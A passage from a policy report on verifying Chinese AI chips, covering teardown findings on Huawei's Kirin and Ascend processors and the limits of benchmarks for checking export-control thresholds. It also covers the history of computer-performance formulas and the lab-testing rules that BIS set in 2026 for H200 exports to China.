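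Huawei's next AI processor, the Ascend 910C, began shipping in quantity in 2025. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received one and had released its first analyses to early-access subscribers. The results became public on 3 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples, and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

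The 910C's memory was HBM2E, an older generation, according to GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'*. HBM2E stacks reach about 400 to 460 GB/s each, so the chip's eight stacks should provide roughly 3,200 to 3,700 GB/s in total. IFP's figures imply about 3,200 GB/s, at the bottom of that range.

TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since halted production of it. This is again close to an admission from the maker, and it explains how a chip shipped in 2025 could contain dies that Huawei could no longer buy. Bloomberg's report refers to "at least some" 910Cs. Others may contain dies from SMIC, and a buyer could not tell from the outside.

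### The Kirin 9030

Huawei launched the Mate 80 phones in late November 2025. The process used to make their Kirin 9030 processor was disputed until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), dated 11 December, identified it as SMIC's N+3. The report judged N+3 well short of commercial 5 nm.

A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3 as "approaching 5nm-class technology". In June, before anyone had found a chip made on it, the firm had used the label "5nm (N+3)". The silicon had not changed in that time, but a reader who followed only the headlines could have put N+3 on either side of a 5 nm limit.

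The comparison by Ahmad and Wagner in June 2026 is the clearest case of one laboratory checking another's work. Their company, SemiAnalysis, competes with TechInsights. It opened its own samples of the phone and reached the same conclusion about N+3, putting its density just above that of TSMC's N6. heise online had already reached much the same conclusion in *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, based on TechInsights' first statement.

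### The verdicts side by side

| Chip and date of finding | Belief beforehand | Finding | Time from sale to finding | Independent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa bitcoin chip, mid-2022 | SMIC's best known process was 14 nm, though insiders expected 7 nm | SMIC 7 nm class (N+1) | About a year | No second teardown; dispute over the label |
| Kirin 9000S, 2023 | Maker and process unknown | SMIC 7 nm (N+2) | Days | Yes, a second firm |
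| Kirin 9006C, early 2024 | Possibly SMIC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm, packaged in August 2020 | About a month | None published |
| Ascend 910B, October 2024 | No TSMC chips since 2020, according to Huawei | TSMC die | A year or more | TSMC reportedly matched it to an order |
| Kirin 9020, late 2024 | SMIC 6 nm | SMIC 7 nm (N+2) | Weeks | Yes, but from a photograph |
| Kirin X90, June 2025 | SMIC 5 nm equivalent (N+3) | SMIC 7 nm (N+2) | About a month | None published |
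| Ascend 910C, August to October 2025 | Share of foreign parts unknown | TSMC dies, Samsung and SK Hynix HBM2E | Several months | TSMC confirmed the die |
| Kirin 9030, December 2025 | 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 | SMIC N+3 | About two weeks | Yes, a second laboratory six months later |

Nobody has publicly overturned any of the eight findings, but even eight correct findings in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 30 per cent. The physical evidence is a better reason to trust them. The competing answers were usually a whole process generation apart, so a measurement error of a few per cent could not have led to the wrong one. For the two Ascend chips, TSMC's own statements also provide something close to a known correct answer to check the findings against.

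The laboratories that took apart Huawei's chips knew which chip they had and what was rumoured about it, whereas the IAEA's analysts test environmental samples without knowing where they came from. Only the Kirin 9000S and the Kirin 9030 have a published finding from a second firm that could have contradicted the first firm's.

Identifying a chip's manufacturer may also become harder. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If both companies run the same process, a cross-section may show which process was used but not which company made the chip. Enforcing a control that names SMIC would then require other evidence.

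Die analysis has never identified the machines used to make a chip. Abt explained in 2022 that it shows structures, materials and dimensions, but that there was "no way to specifically identify" the tools. This limits how well a teardown can test a claim like Huawei's in September 2026 that its newest phone chip contained no American technology. Drawing on earlier reporting, TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026) points out that SMIC still depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and on older American equipment.

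There is much less evidence about speed. The public findings on the two Ascend processors include no measured speeds, even though 3A090 limits speed. For the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner relied on tests by outside reviewers who ran programs on working phones. Early results of that kind can mislead. heise online reported a first score of 1,131 points on one processor core, compared with almost 4,000 for Apple's newest phone chip, but warned that the Kirin's full potential might be higher.

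Teardowns provide no information about volumes, which are estimated from orders and production data. Notebookcheck cites an expected output of 653,000 Ascend 910Cs with two TSMC dies each, which would use about 1.3 million dies. Cryptopolitan's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary* (2025) credits its larger total to SemiAnalysis, but Cryptopolitan specialises in cryptocurrency and is a weak source. If the total is right, Huawei obtained enough dies for up to 1.45 million 910Cs.

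Teardowns also can't measure yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, because a laboratory buys finished products, and every die in them has already passed testing. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights argues that N+3 will give low yields on large AI chips, because the process is new and large dies are more likely to contain a defect. The argument is reasonable, but it is a forecast by people who have seen only working dies. In 2022, Abt similarly guessed that SMIC's 7 nm output was very limited, and about a year later a flagship phone came out with a chip made on the next version of the process.

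### Which chips get examined, and by whom

All eight chips were in products that a laboratory could obtain. Six of the eight findings are about consumer products or a bitcoin miner, and anyone can buy a phone or laptop in a Chinese shop. AI processors usually go to large companies in servers, so the delay was longer for the Ascends. A processor that Huawei made only for its own data centres or for the army might never reach a laboratory.

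News value also affects which chips are torn down. Bloomberg News paid for teardowns of the Mate 60 Pro and the Qingyun laptop because people suspected a breakthrough, so published teardowns over-represent chips that were the subject of rumours. The rumours about the 9006C, 9020 and X90 all overstated SMIC's capabilities, but these three cases do not show how often such rumours are wrong in general. A treaty inspectorate would also have to sample chips that have attracted no public interest.

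Few laboratories do this work, and TechInsights, based in Ottawa, made or supplied most of the findings in the table. Ahmad and Wagner write that it has had virtually no credible competition for decades and that its private-equity owner is selling it. They work for a rival that spent a year and a half building a laboratory in Oregon and sells teardowns to data-centre clients, so their criticism of TechInsights for underinvesting is somewhat less reliable. The record has no measurements from a second firm for most of these chips, so it clearly depends on TechInsights.

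The details are also available only to paying customers. TechInsights published its verdict on the Kirin 9030 in a short statement but kept the density comparisons for subscribers. Its full study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), followed three months later, also for subscribers. Jones declined to publish the exact pitches of the MinerVa chip because readers would need to buy them from TechInsights. This is understandable because report sales fund the microscopes, but a government accused based on such a report would want the images, the number of cuts and the calibration data.

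China has made teardowns harder for TechInsights, the leading firm. On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg's report on the 910C, the Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. The listing bars the firm from doing business with organisations or individuals in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) lists the order as Announcement No. 10 of 2025, which named 14 foreign entities, several of them defence companies. The listing also covers nine TechInsights subsidiaries and has no end date, according to Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025).

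The ban did not stop the Kirin 9030 teardown two months later, presumably because a phone is easy to carry out of the country. It could matter more for AI servers, because a laboratory has to find someone willing to sell one. A treaty would require the host government to give inspectors access to samples, but TechInsights has no such right, and the Chinese government can punish it for publishing.

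### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026 without naming the process used to make it. The maker and process are uncertain, and this time so is the meaning of "density", because the chip consists of two stacked dies.

Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding. In an ordinary chip, signals that cross a large block spend much of their time in the wires, and designers add small amplifiers called repeaters, which use power. According to Ahmad and Wagner, LogicFolding splits a single logic block between two dies bonded with their wiring sides facing each other, so some long paths across the block become short paths between the layers. They say it goes beyond AMD's stacked products, in which the extra die carries cache or connections. Huawei plans to raise the speed of its fastest core from 2.75 GHz in the Kirin 9030 to about 5 GHz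 by 2031.

According to TechRadar, Huawei says the 9050 Pro has about 50 million vertical connections, spaced roughly 1.5 micrometres apart, and a top clock speed of 3.1 GHz. Kurnal's independent die photographs have since shown two dies of 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 square millimetres each, according to *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A grid with 1.5-micrometre spacing would fit about 54 million connections on a die of that size, so Huawei's connection count is plausible.

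The Chinese video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro and rebuilt the chip's interior in 3D. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the compute die is made on SMIC's N+3 process and the second die on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 connections called through-silicon vias carry power and signals from the substrate through the lower die to the upper one. The space kept clear around them takes up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area.

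*Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) reports that the lower die holds mostly cache and the circuits for external connections. In the fastest core, according to Bùi, most of the units that do the calculations are in the upper die, and the core's caches are directly beneath the circuits that fetch data from them. The graphics and AI blocks are split in a similar way. Each block spans both dies, as Huawei's term suggests, but this division is closer to AMD's stacked cache than to logic folded in half. The iXBT article describes the two dies the other way up, with memory above, so the public description is not yet settled.

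Huawei says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from about 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Both figures are per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, the area it covers when seen from above. The new chip has two layers of silicon, so by Huawei's figures each layer averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre, about a quarter less than the Kirin 9030 Pro's single layer.

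Huawei also counts transistors differently from others. SemiAnalysis measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030, while Huawei's figure is 155 million. Intel's newest process reaches about 184 million by SemiAnalysis's method, so an inspector who took Huawei's 238 million for a process density would wrongly conclude that SMIC had overtaken Intel. Ahmad and Wagner warned of this mistake before the chip appeared. They calculated that a forthcoming AMD processor would reach 460 million if one counted its stacked dies the way Huawei does.

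When a rule limits the number of transistors, the risk is an underestimate. An inspector who photographed only the upper die and multiplied its area by the density of N+3 would get 13.7 billion transistors. Huawei's figure implies 28.7 billion, just short of the foundry rule's limit of 30 billion. A chip made the same way with a footprint of 127 square millimetres would exceed that limit, but the inspector's estimate would be less than half of it. A cross-section through the whole package avoids the mistake because it shows both layers.

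The marking on the package is less helpful. A chip that Huawei exhibited in October 2026 is marked "HiSilicon" and "2035", according to *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026). As a date code, 2035 would mean week 35 of 2020, the week the Kirin 9006C was packaged. Nobody was making N+3 chips then, so the number must mean something else.

Measurement alone cannot determine the 9050 Pro's performance density. BIS counts only the area of logic dies, and the chip's lower die is mostly cache, with some connection circuits and perhaps some logic. Counting that die as logic would double the area and halve the performance density. The rule does not apply to a phone chip like this one, but Huawei also plans to use stacked logic in its AI processors, where the rule would apply.

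## What can a performance test prove?

Die analysis doesn't reveal a chip's clock speed, so to measure how fast the chip is, an inspector has to run a calculation of known size on it and time how long that takes.

A reading above the limit practically settles the question, because a chip that reaches some speed in a test can run at least that fast. A reading below the limit leaves the question open. The chip may really be slow, but the program may also have used it badly, the chip may have lacked power or cooling, or the owner may have limited it on purpose. An inspector who simply compares readings with the limit will therefore raise few false alarms but may wrongly clear many chips. By contrast, the gamma-ray detectors that IAEA inspectors use on uranium are about as likely to read too high as too low.

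A high reading is conclusive only if the chip did the work, so the inspector should choose random inputs, time the run with a clock the owner doesn't control, and check the answers. Checking takes far fewer operations than the work itself. For example, a chip performs about 1.1 trillion operations to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers) with 8,192 rows and columns each. The inspector can check the product by multiplying it by a random column of numbers, multiplying the same column by the second original matrix and then the first, and comparing the two results. This takes about 400 million operations, and a wrong product almost never passes.

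### A set of tests

No single program covers everything that the American rules limit, so an inspector would need several.

| Test | What the chip does | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix multiplication, once for each number format | Multiplies large matrices without skipping zeros | TPP |
| Memory copy | Moves blocks of data much larger than its on-chip storage | Total DRAM bandwidth |
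| Link test | Exchanges data with other chips | Interconnect bandwidth |
| Clock and power log | Runs during all the other tests | Why a reading is low |

Matrix multiplication is a good test of TPP because it consists almost entirely of multiply-accumulates, the operations that BIS counts. Large matrices work best, up to a point. Doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four, so the arithmetic units spend less time waiting for memory. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of Nvidia's H100 and H200, used matrices with 32,768 rows because larger ones hit a severe memory bottleneck on the H100. The study reports 50 complete runs on each chip at every power setting.

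The highest TPP across number formats counts, so the inspector has to repeat the multiplication in every format the chip supports and confirm which arithmetic the chip is using. IFP explains that the H100 and H200 can store numbers in 4 bits but calculate with them only in 8 bits. An inspector who fed such a chip 4-bit numbers and multiplied the measured speed by 4 would get half the true TPP.

A memory test can overstate a chip's memory bandwidth. In *Ascend to Science*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran scientific programs on Huawei's Ascend processors at Pengcheng Laboratory. One program seemed to run faster than the memory could supply it with data, because it was reusing data already on the chip. The Ascend 910B has 192 megabytes of shared on-chip storage, so an inspector who copied blocks smaller than that could measure the on-chip storage instead of the DRAM and wrongly conclude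 that the chip exceeds the limit.

Measured link speed depends heavily on the pattern of traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two kinds of data exchange on a Huawei system of 384 Ascend processors. With eight participants, one kind moved 71 GB/s per participant and the other 131 GB/s over the same network. With 256 participants, the figures fell to 54 and 103 GB/s. The team, from Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, attributed the decline in the slower exchange to how it is currently implemented. None of these figures is the capacity of the links, and a link test can't prove that the capacity is no higher than an exporter has declared.

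A clock log from the maker's software may not show the chip's true speed. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) that AMD's driver did not show a drop in the MI250X's clock, so they read the clock from inside the running program. They also let each chip warm up for at least ten rounds, timed at least 30 more and tested the configurations in random order.

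### Why a reading falls below the calculated peak

TPP is based on a chip's theoretical peak. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance*, a page in an online collection of mathematical software, describes this peak as the speed the vendor is "guaranteed never to exceed". (It assumes the rated clock speed, so a chip running above that speed could exceed it.)

AMD's MI300A, the processor in the El Capitan supercomputer, has 228 compute units, each of which can perform 2,048 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At its top clock speed of 2.1 GHz, it can perform 981 trillion of these operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,700.

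Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran first ran a loop of one matrix instruction whose inputs never left the compute units, so memory could not slow it down. It reached 822 trillion operations a second, or 84 per cent of AMD's peak figure. The entire shortfall came from the clock, which must have been running at about 1.76 GHz. When they rescaled the result to 2.1 GHz, it matched AMD's figure to within 0.02 per cent.

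A full matrix multiplication also has to move data, and the best results were 58 to 60 per cent of the peak for 16-bit operations and 55 per cent for 8-bit. With matrices of only 1,024 rows, AMD's newer library reached 138 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 14 per cent of the peak.

A performance test of the older MI250X could lead an inspector to clear it wrongly, because the chip may reach only a low share of its peak speed. AMD rates it at 383 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 6,130, well above the 4,800 limit in 3A090.a. The fastest multiplication that Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran ran on the whole package reached 287 trillion, equivalent to a TPP of 4,590, so an inspector who relied on it would clear a controlled chip. The instruction loop reached 179 trillion on one of the chip's two dies. If both dies kept up that speed together, the measured TPP would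 be about 5,730, enough to prove that the chip is above the limit.

Nvidia's chips show the same difference between the arithmetic units and complete programs. *The Tensor-Core Beamformer* (2025), a paper on processing signals with Nvidia processors, reports tests of several models using loops that avoided the memory. All the models came close to the peak calculated from their actual clock speed except the GH200, which reached about 65 per cent. In the comparison by Zuo and colleagues, a routine that computes attention, a central step in language models, reached 66.7 per cent of the peak on Nvidia's H800.

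Supercomputers have the longest public record of measured and theoretical speeds. The TOP500 project ranks them by Linpack, a program that solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the leading machine, in Shenzhen, achieved 2.198 quintillion operations a second, 80 per cent of its theoretical peak of 2.736 quintillion. Linpack depends mainly on matrix multiplication, and operators tune their machines for it to get a high place on the list. On HPCG, a test that relies much more on memory, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists the same machine at 22 quadrillion operations a second, which is 0.8 per cent of its peak and about a hundredth of its Linpack speed.

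### Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power. Researchers therefore have no official peak against which to compare their readings, and the figures they use differ:

- *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on encrypted computing, gives 295 trillion 16-bit operations a second for a version called the 910B3, derived from Huawei's software documentation.
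- *AscSpMM* (2026), a paper on another type of matrix multiplication, gives 313 trillion for the same 910B3.
- *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 trillion for a 910B with 24 cores.
- *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* cites an estimate of about 400 trillion, based on a teardown.

Several of these figures probably describe similar hardware with different core counts and clock speeds. Each core in this design can perform 4,096 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. Twenty cores give 295 trillion operations a second at 1.8 GHz and 313 trillion at 1.91 GHz, while 24 cores at 1.91 GHz give 376 trillion.

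The two figures for the 910B3 correspond to TPPs of 4,720 and 5,010, on opposite sides of the 4,800 limit. A chip at 4,720 would still be controlled under BIS's performance-density test unless its logic covered more than about 797 square millimetres. But an inspector applying only a TPP limit would need to know which figure was correct.

A benchmark does not settle whether the 20-core 910B is above or below a TPP of 4,800. Xue and colleagues measured 259 trillion operations a second on the chip, equivalent to a TPP of 4,140, which proves that it is above 2,400, where 3A090.b begins. The measured speed is 88 per cent of a 295 trillion peak, which would put the chip below 4,800, and 83 per cent of a 313 trillion peak, which would put it above. Both percentages are plausible.

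It is easier to tell which side of the limit the 910C falls on. Xue and colleagues measured 324 trillion operations a second on one of its two dies, about 86 per cent of the peak they give for it. That is a TPP of 5,180, so one die alone proves that the chip exceeds 4,800. Zuo and colleagues tested 8-bit multiplication on one die with six combinations of matrix shape and grouping and reached 77 to 83 per cent of the peak. Memory bandwidth did not limit the speed, since the multiplications used at most 327 GB/s, about a fifth of what Xue and colleagues list for the die. On the attention routine, the share of the peak fell to 65.4 per cent.

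The headline results of Zuo and colleagues also imply a peak speed for the whole chip. They report 6,688 tokens (pieces of text) a second per chip, or 4.45 tokens a second for every trillion operations a second of peak speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,503 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a TPP of about 12,020, almost the same as the 12,032 implied by IFP's figures. Both figures may come from Huawei, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Huawei and Pengcheng papers also disagree about the number of cores on a die, with the first giving 24 and the second 25.

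The table compares the fastest measured 16-bit matrix multiplication on each chip with the chip's calculated peak, in trillions of operations per second. The MI300X figure comes from an independent test reported in the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The other figures come from Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran and from Xue and colleagues.

| Chip | Measured speed | Calculated peak | Share of peak | Reading as TPP | Calculated TPP |
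|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 287 | 383 | 75% | 4,590 | 6,130 |
| AMD MI300A | 590 | 981 | 60% | 9,440 | 15,700 |
| AMD MI300X | about 620 | 1,307 | 47% | 9,920 | 20,900 |
| Ascend 910B, 20 cores | 259 | 295 | 88% | 4,140 | 4,720 |
| Ascend 910C, one die | 324 | 379 | 86% | 5,180 | 6,060 |

The Huawei chips come closer to their calculated peaks than AMD's do, but this doesn't show that they are better chips. Assuming a lower peak makes the share of the peak that a chip reaches look higher, and the teams used different programs and software.

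### Software from the chip's maker

To test a processor, an inspector needs a driver, a compiler that translates programs into the chip's own instructions, and usually a library of ready-made routines. Huawei supplies all of these for its Ascend chips in a software package called CANN. Xue and colleagues warn that their results depend on the current state of Huawei's compiler and its runtime (the software that launches programs on the chip).

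The survey attributes the low MI300X reading to AMD's immature software. In *The Tensor-Core Beamformer*, the GH200 fell short because the test program did not use a newer programming interface, which is the only way to reach full speed on Nvidia chips of that generation. Both readings understated what the hardware could do.

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found several such effects on the MI300A. The method the library chose first was up to 25 per cent slower than its fastest method, and in a freshly started program it could be 35 times slower. Two ways of compiling the same instruction loop differed in speed by 41 to 43 per cent. One 8-bit format in PyTorch, a popular AI programming tool, returned invalid numbers because AMD's chip encodes 8-bit values differently. They could not use a well-known solver benchmark to compare the two chips because its 16-bit stage did no work on the MI250X.

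Inspectors can avoid the library by writing their own instruction loops and checking that the compiled code contains the intended instructions. This requires accurate documentation of the instruction set, and inspectors still depend on the maker's driver. The loop will miss any faster instruction that is undocumented. Better software can also speed up an old chip without any change to the hardware, so even a careful measurement shows only the highest speed reached so far.

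### An error budget near 21,000

A test that reaches 90 per cent of peak gives a reading of 18,810 for a chip with a TPP of 20,900, just under the January 2026 limit of 21,000. It gives 18,990 for a chip over the limit at 21,100. Both readings are far below 21,000, so the inspector has to divide by 0.9 to recover the true TPP.

The two readings differ by less than 1 per cent. If the second chip reached 89.1 per cent of its peak instead of 90, its reading would also be 18,810. If the inspector knew only that the test reaches between 85 and 95 per cent of peak, a reading of 18,810 could come from any chip with a TPP between 19,800 and about 22,130.

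The AMD results show this problem in practice. The MI300X's calculated TPP is a third higher than the MI300A's, but its reading in the table is only 5 per cent higher. An inspector who assumed both chips reached the same share of peak would estimate the MI300X's TPP at about 16,500 instead of 20,900.

To distinguish a chip at 20,900 from one at 21,100, with a 5 per cent risk of misclassifying either, the inspector would need a total error of about 0.3 per cent. The MI300A and MI250X results show that the usual sources of variation are much larger than this.

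| Source of variation | Size |
|---|---|
| Two MI300As of the same model | Up to 4.0% |
| Two dies in one MI250X | Up to 6.7% |
| Two 16-bit number formats on the MI300A | About 4% |
| The library's first choice of method or its best one | Up to 25% |
| Two ways of compiling the same instruction loop | 41 to 43% |
| Matrices full of zeros or random numbers | Up to 44.5% |

The inspector can remove the last four by fixing every detail of the test in advance. Individual chips will still differ, but testing many and averaging the results reduces the effect. If chips of one design typically differ from their average by 2 per cent, the average of 50 chips would be accurate to about 0.3 per cent. Averaging doesn't reduce an error in the assumed share of peak, because that error affects every chip's result in the same way.

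That share is hard to determine because it is the measured speed divided by the true peak, and the true peak is what the inspector wants to know. IAEA inspectors calibrate with reference uranium that is valid for uranium from any country, but a chip inspector would need a reference chip of the same design with an undisputed peak. AMD could supply one for the MI325X, but no such reference exists for an undocumented chip from a government under suspicion.

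An instruction loop with a clock log is a better method. Dividing the measured speed by the measured clock speed gives the number of operations per pulse, and on the two AMD chips the result agreed with the datasheet to within 0.05 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a TPP of 20,900 from 21,000. The inspector would then multiply by the highest clock speed the chip allows. The MI300X and MI325X both have a calculated TPP of about 20,918 at 2.1 GHz, and would exceed 21,000 at about 2.108 GHz. The test shows the clock speed during the run, but not whether a change of settings would allow a higher one.

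### Why regulators chose formulas

In the 1990s, American officials limited computer exports by Composite Theoretical Performance, a calculated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. By 2006 they considered it obsolete. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes it as hard to calculate and poor at ranking computers. The measure counted arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary microprocessors had become good at, and this could overstate a machine's ability to do scientific computing by up to a factor of two.

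In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's needs and its benchmark tests. Since 1999 people had proposed alternatives ranging from counting processors to formulas that included memory and interconnect bandwidth. BIS rejected them because they posed definition problems or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. BIS did not explain why it stopped short of requiring a benchmark, but the same objections apply. Officials would have had to specify the program, problem size and software, and manufacturers would have had to help tune them.

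The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, was another formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on it in December 2005. The exporter takes the peak 64-bit speed of each processor, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = (peak speed of processor 1 × its weight) + (peak speed of processor 2 × its weight) + ...

The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, where the weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the limit at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

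Benchmarks influenced this formula but were not part of it. BIS based the 0.9 on an analysis of applications and Linpack results, and called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines performed relative to vector machines. It also cited Chinese clusters on the TOP500 list as evidence that computers below the new limit were already available abroad. Officials used measured speeds to set the limit, but exporters checked a computer against it with a calculation, which they could do before a sale and without running the computer. Two exporters with the same specifications would get the same answer.

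BIS gave all non-vector computers the same weight of 0.3, although it acknowledged that existing computers varied widely in efficiency. TPP has no such weights, so two chips with the same peak are equal in law even if one reaches 47 per cent of that peak and the other 88 per cent. BIS has also gone back to counting short numbers, because AI programs use them heavily.

Governments have kept the 2006 approach for ordinary computers. They agreed in December 2009 to raise the Adjusted Peak Performance limit, according to BIS, and manufacturers still calculate their products' figures for customers. AMD (2026) listed export compliance figures for its EPYC server processors in April, with a standard warning that software changes and firmware upgrades could make them inaccurate.

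## How does the United States test chips before export to China?

Since 15 January 2026, BIS's licence policy has required companies to have an independent American laboratory check Nvidia's H200 and similar processors against stated figures before exporting them from the United States to China.

The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it and that fall below its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The exporter has to certify that it will meet a list of conditions, including the laboratory check. If the exporter neither provides that certification nor promises to provide it before export, BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence.

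### What the exporter and the laboratory have to do

The exporter declares five figures for the chip: total processing performance (TPP), total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory inside the package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The exporter must also explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch or an earlier shipment.

The exporter also chooses the laboratory and gives BIS its name and American address. To qualify, a laboratory must:

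- have its headquarters in the United States, and not be under the control of a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo;
- test the chips in the United States;
- hold no ownership or financial stake in any party to the deal, and gain nothing from the export except its fee;
- have the expertise to confirm the exporter's figures.

BIS requires a review of every shipment, but its explanation of the rule allows the laboratory to review a representative sample of a batch. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter can't pick the slowest chips.

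The laboratory must then confirm that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and packaged memory are "at or below" the figures in the application. BIS left peak power out of this list, although the laboratory must also certify in general terms that the exporter has described the chip accurately. Peak power would have been a useful cross-check, because a chip with a secretly raised clock speed usually draws more power.

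The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who must send it to BIS before exporting the chips. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to the more lenient review until they tell BIS that they have chosen another qualified laboratory.

These terms only partly protect the laboratory's independence. The exporter picks the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails a shipment may lose a customer. BIS's power to revoke gives laboratories a reason to test carefully, but BIS would first have to find out that a laboratory had been careless. The ownership clause bars a laboratory from holding a stake in the exporter, but doesn't expressly bar an exporter from holding a stake in the laboratory. BIS would presumably refuse such an arrangement, because its explanation of the rule requires laboratories to be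 free of ties to manufacturers.

BIS requires testing by one laboratory, which already has the exporter's figures when it starts. The IAEA takes more precautions with its environmental samples, having at least two laboratories examine each swipe blind.

### What BIS left open

BIS did not prescribe a test method, sample size or tolerance. A laboratory could treat either five or 500 chips as a representative sample of a shipment. BIS also set no rules for sealing the batch after the test, so the exporter's word is the main assurance that the exported chips come from the sampled batch.

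The lack of a method matters most for TPP, because it is a calculated peak. A laboratory could reasonably claim to have confirmed an H200's declared TPP of 15,840 in any of these ways:

1. It could check the chip's identity, look up Nvidia's data sheet and repeat the multiplication. This confirms that the exporter can do arithmetic and that the part is an H200. It doesn't test the speed of the silicon.
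2. It could run a large matrix multiplication and compare the measured speed with the declared figure. Nearly every chip would pass, since measured speeds usually fall well short of the peak. If the program reached 70 per cent of peak, a chip with a true TPP of 22,600 would read as 15,820. The laboratory would find it "at or below" 15,840, although it is over the 21,000 limit.
3. It could run an instruction loop and scale the result to the highest clock speed the chip allows. This comes closest to the legal definition, but it can produce a false alarm. If a genuine H200 could run 2 per cent faster than the clock speed behind its data sheet, its calculated TPP would be 16,157, and a laboratory with no tolerance would have to fail it.

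BIS's two standards also differ. A chip that runs at half its declared speed is "at or below" the figure in the application, but the application would hardly be accurate. The first standard is the one that matters for an export control, because only an understated figure does harm. It lets an exporter declare a figure somewhat higher than the chip's expected performance. An applicant worried about the 2 per cent could declare a TPP of 16,500 for an H200 and still be far below 21,000.

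The other figures raise similar questions, as the table shows.

| Declared figure | What a test on the running chip shows | What could show that the true figure is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | A speed the chip can at least reach | Operations per pulse times the highest clock speed |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | A rate the memory can at least reach | The memory's clock speed and number of data lines |
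| Interconnect bandwidth | A rate that depends on the pattern of traffic | The number of links and the rated speed of each |
| Packaged memory | The capacity that programs can use | The number and type of memory stacks |

Even a chip's packaged memory can be given as two different figures. Nvidia sells the H200 with 141 GB, but its six 24 GB stacks hold 144 GB. In the notes to the rule, BIS defined DRAM bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth but not memory capacity.

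A test at full load also needs substantial equipment. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that a fully loaded server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kW. A laboratory that sampled 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip delivery and ran all 100 chips at once would need 13 such servers and about 130 kW. Reading the chips' identifiers would take far less equipment and power, and the rule does not prevent a laboratory from doing only that.

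### How the regime ran in 2026

For months there were almost no chips to test. In February a House committee asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, how many H200s the department had approved for sale to China. He said his understanding was "so far, none", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*.

BIS then approved exports quickly. By 11 May, it had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs across 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million chips that the two companies had asked to sell (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). But on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite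 approvals*, 2026).

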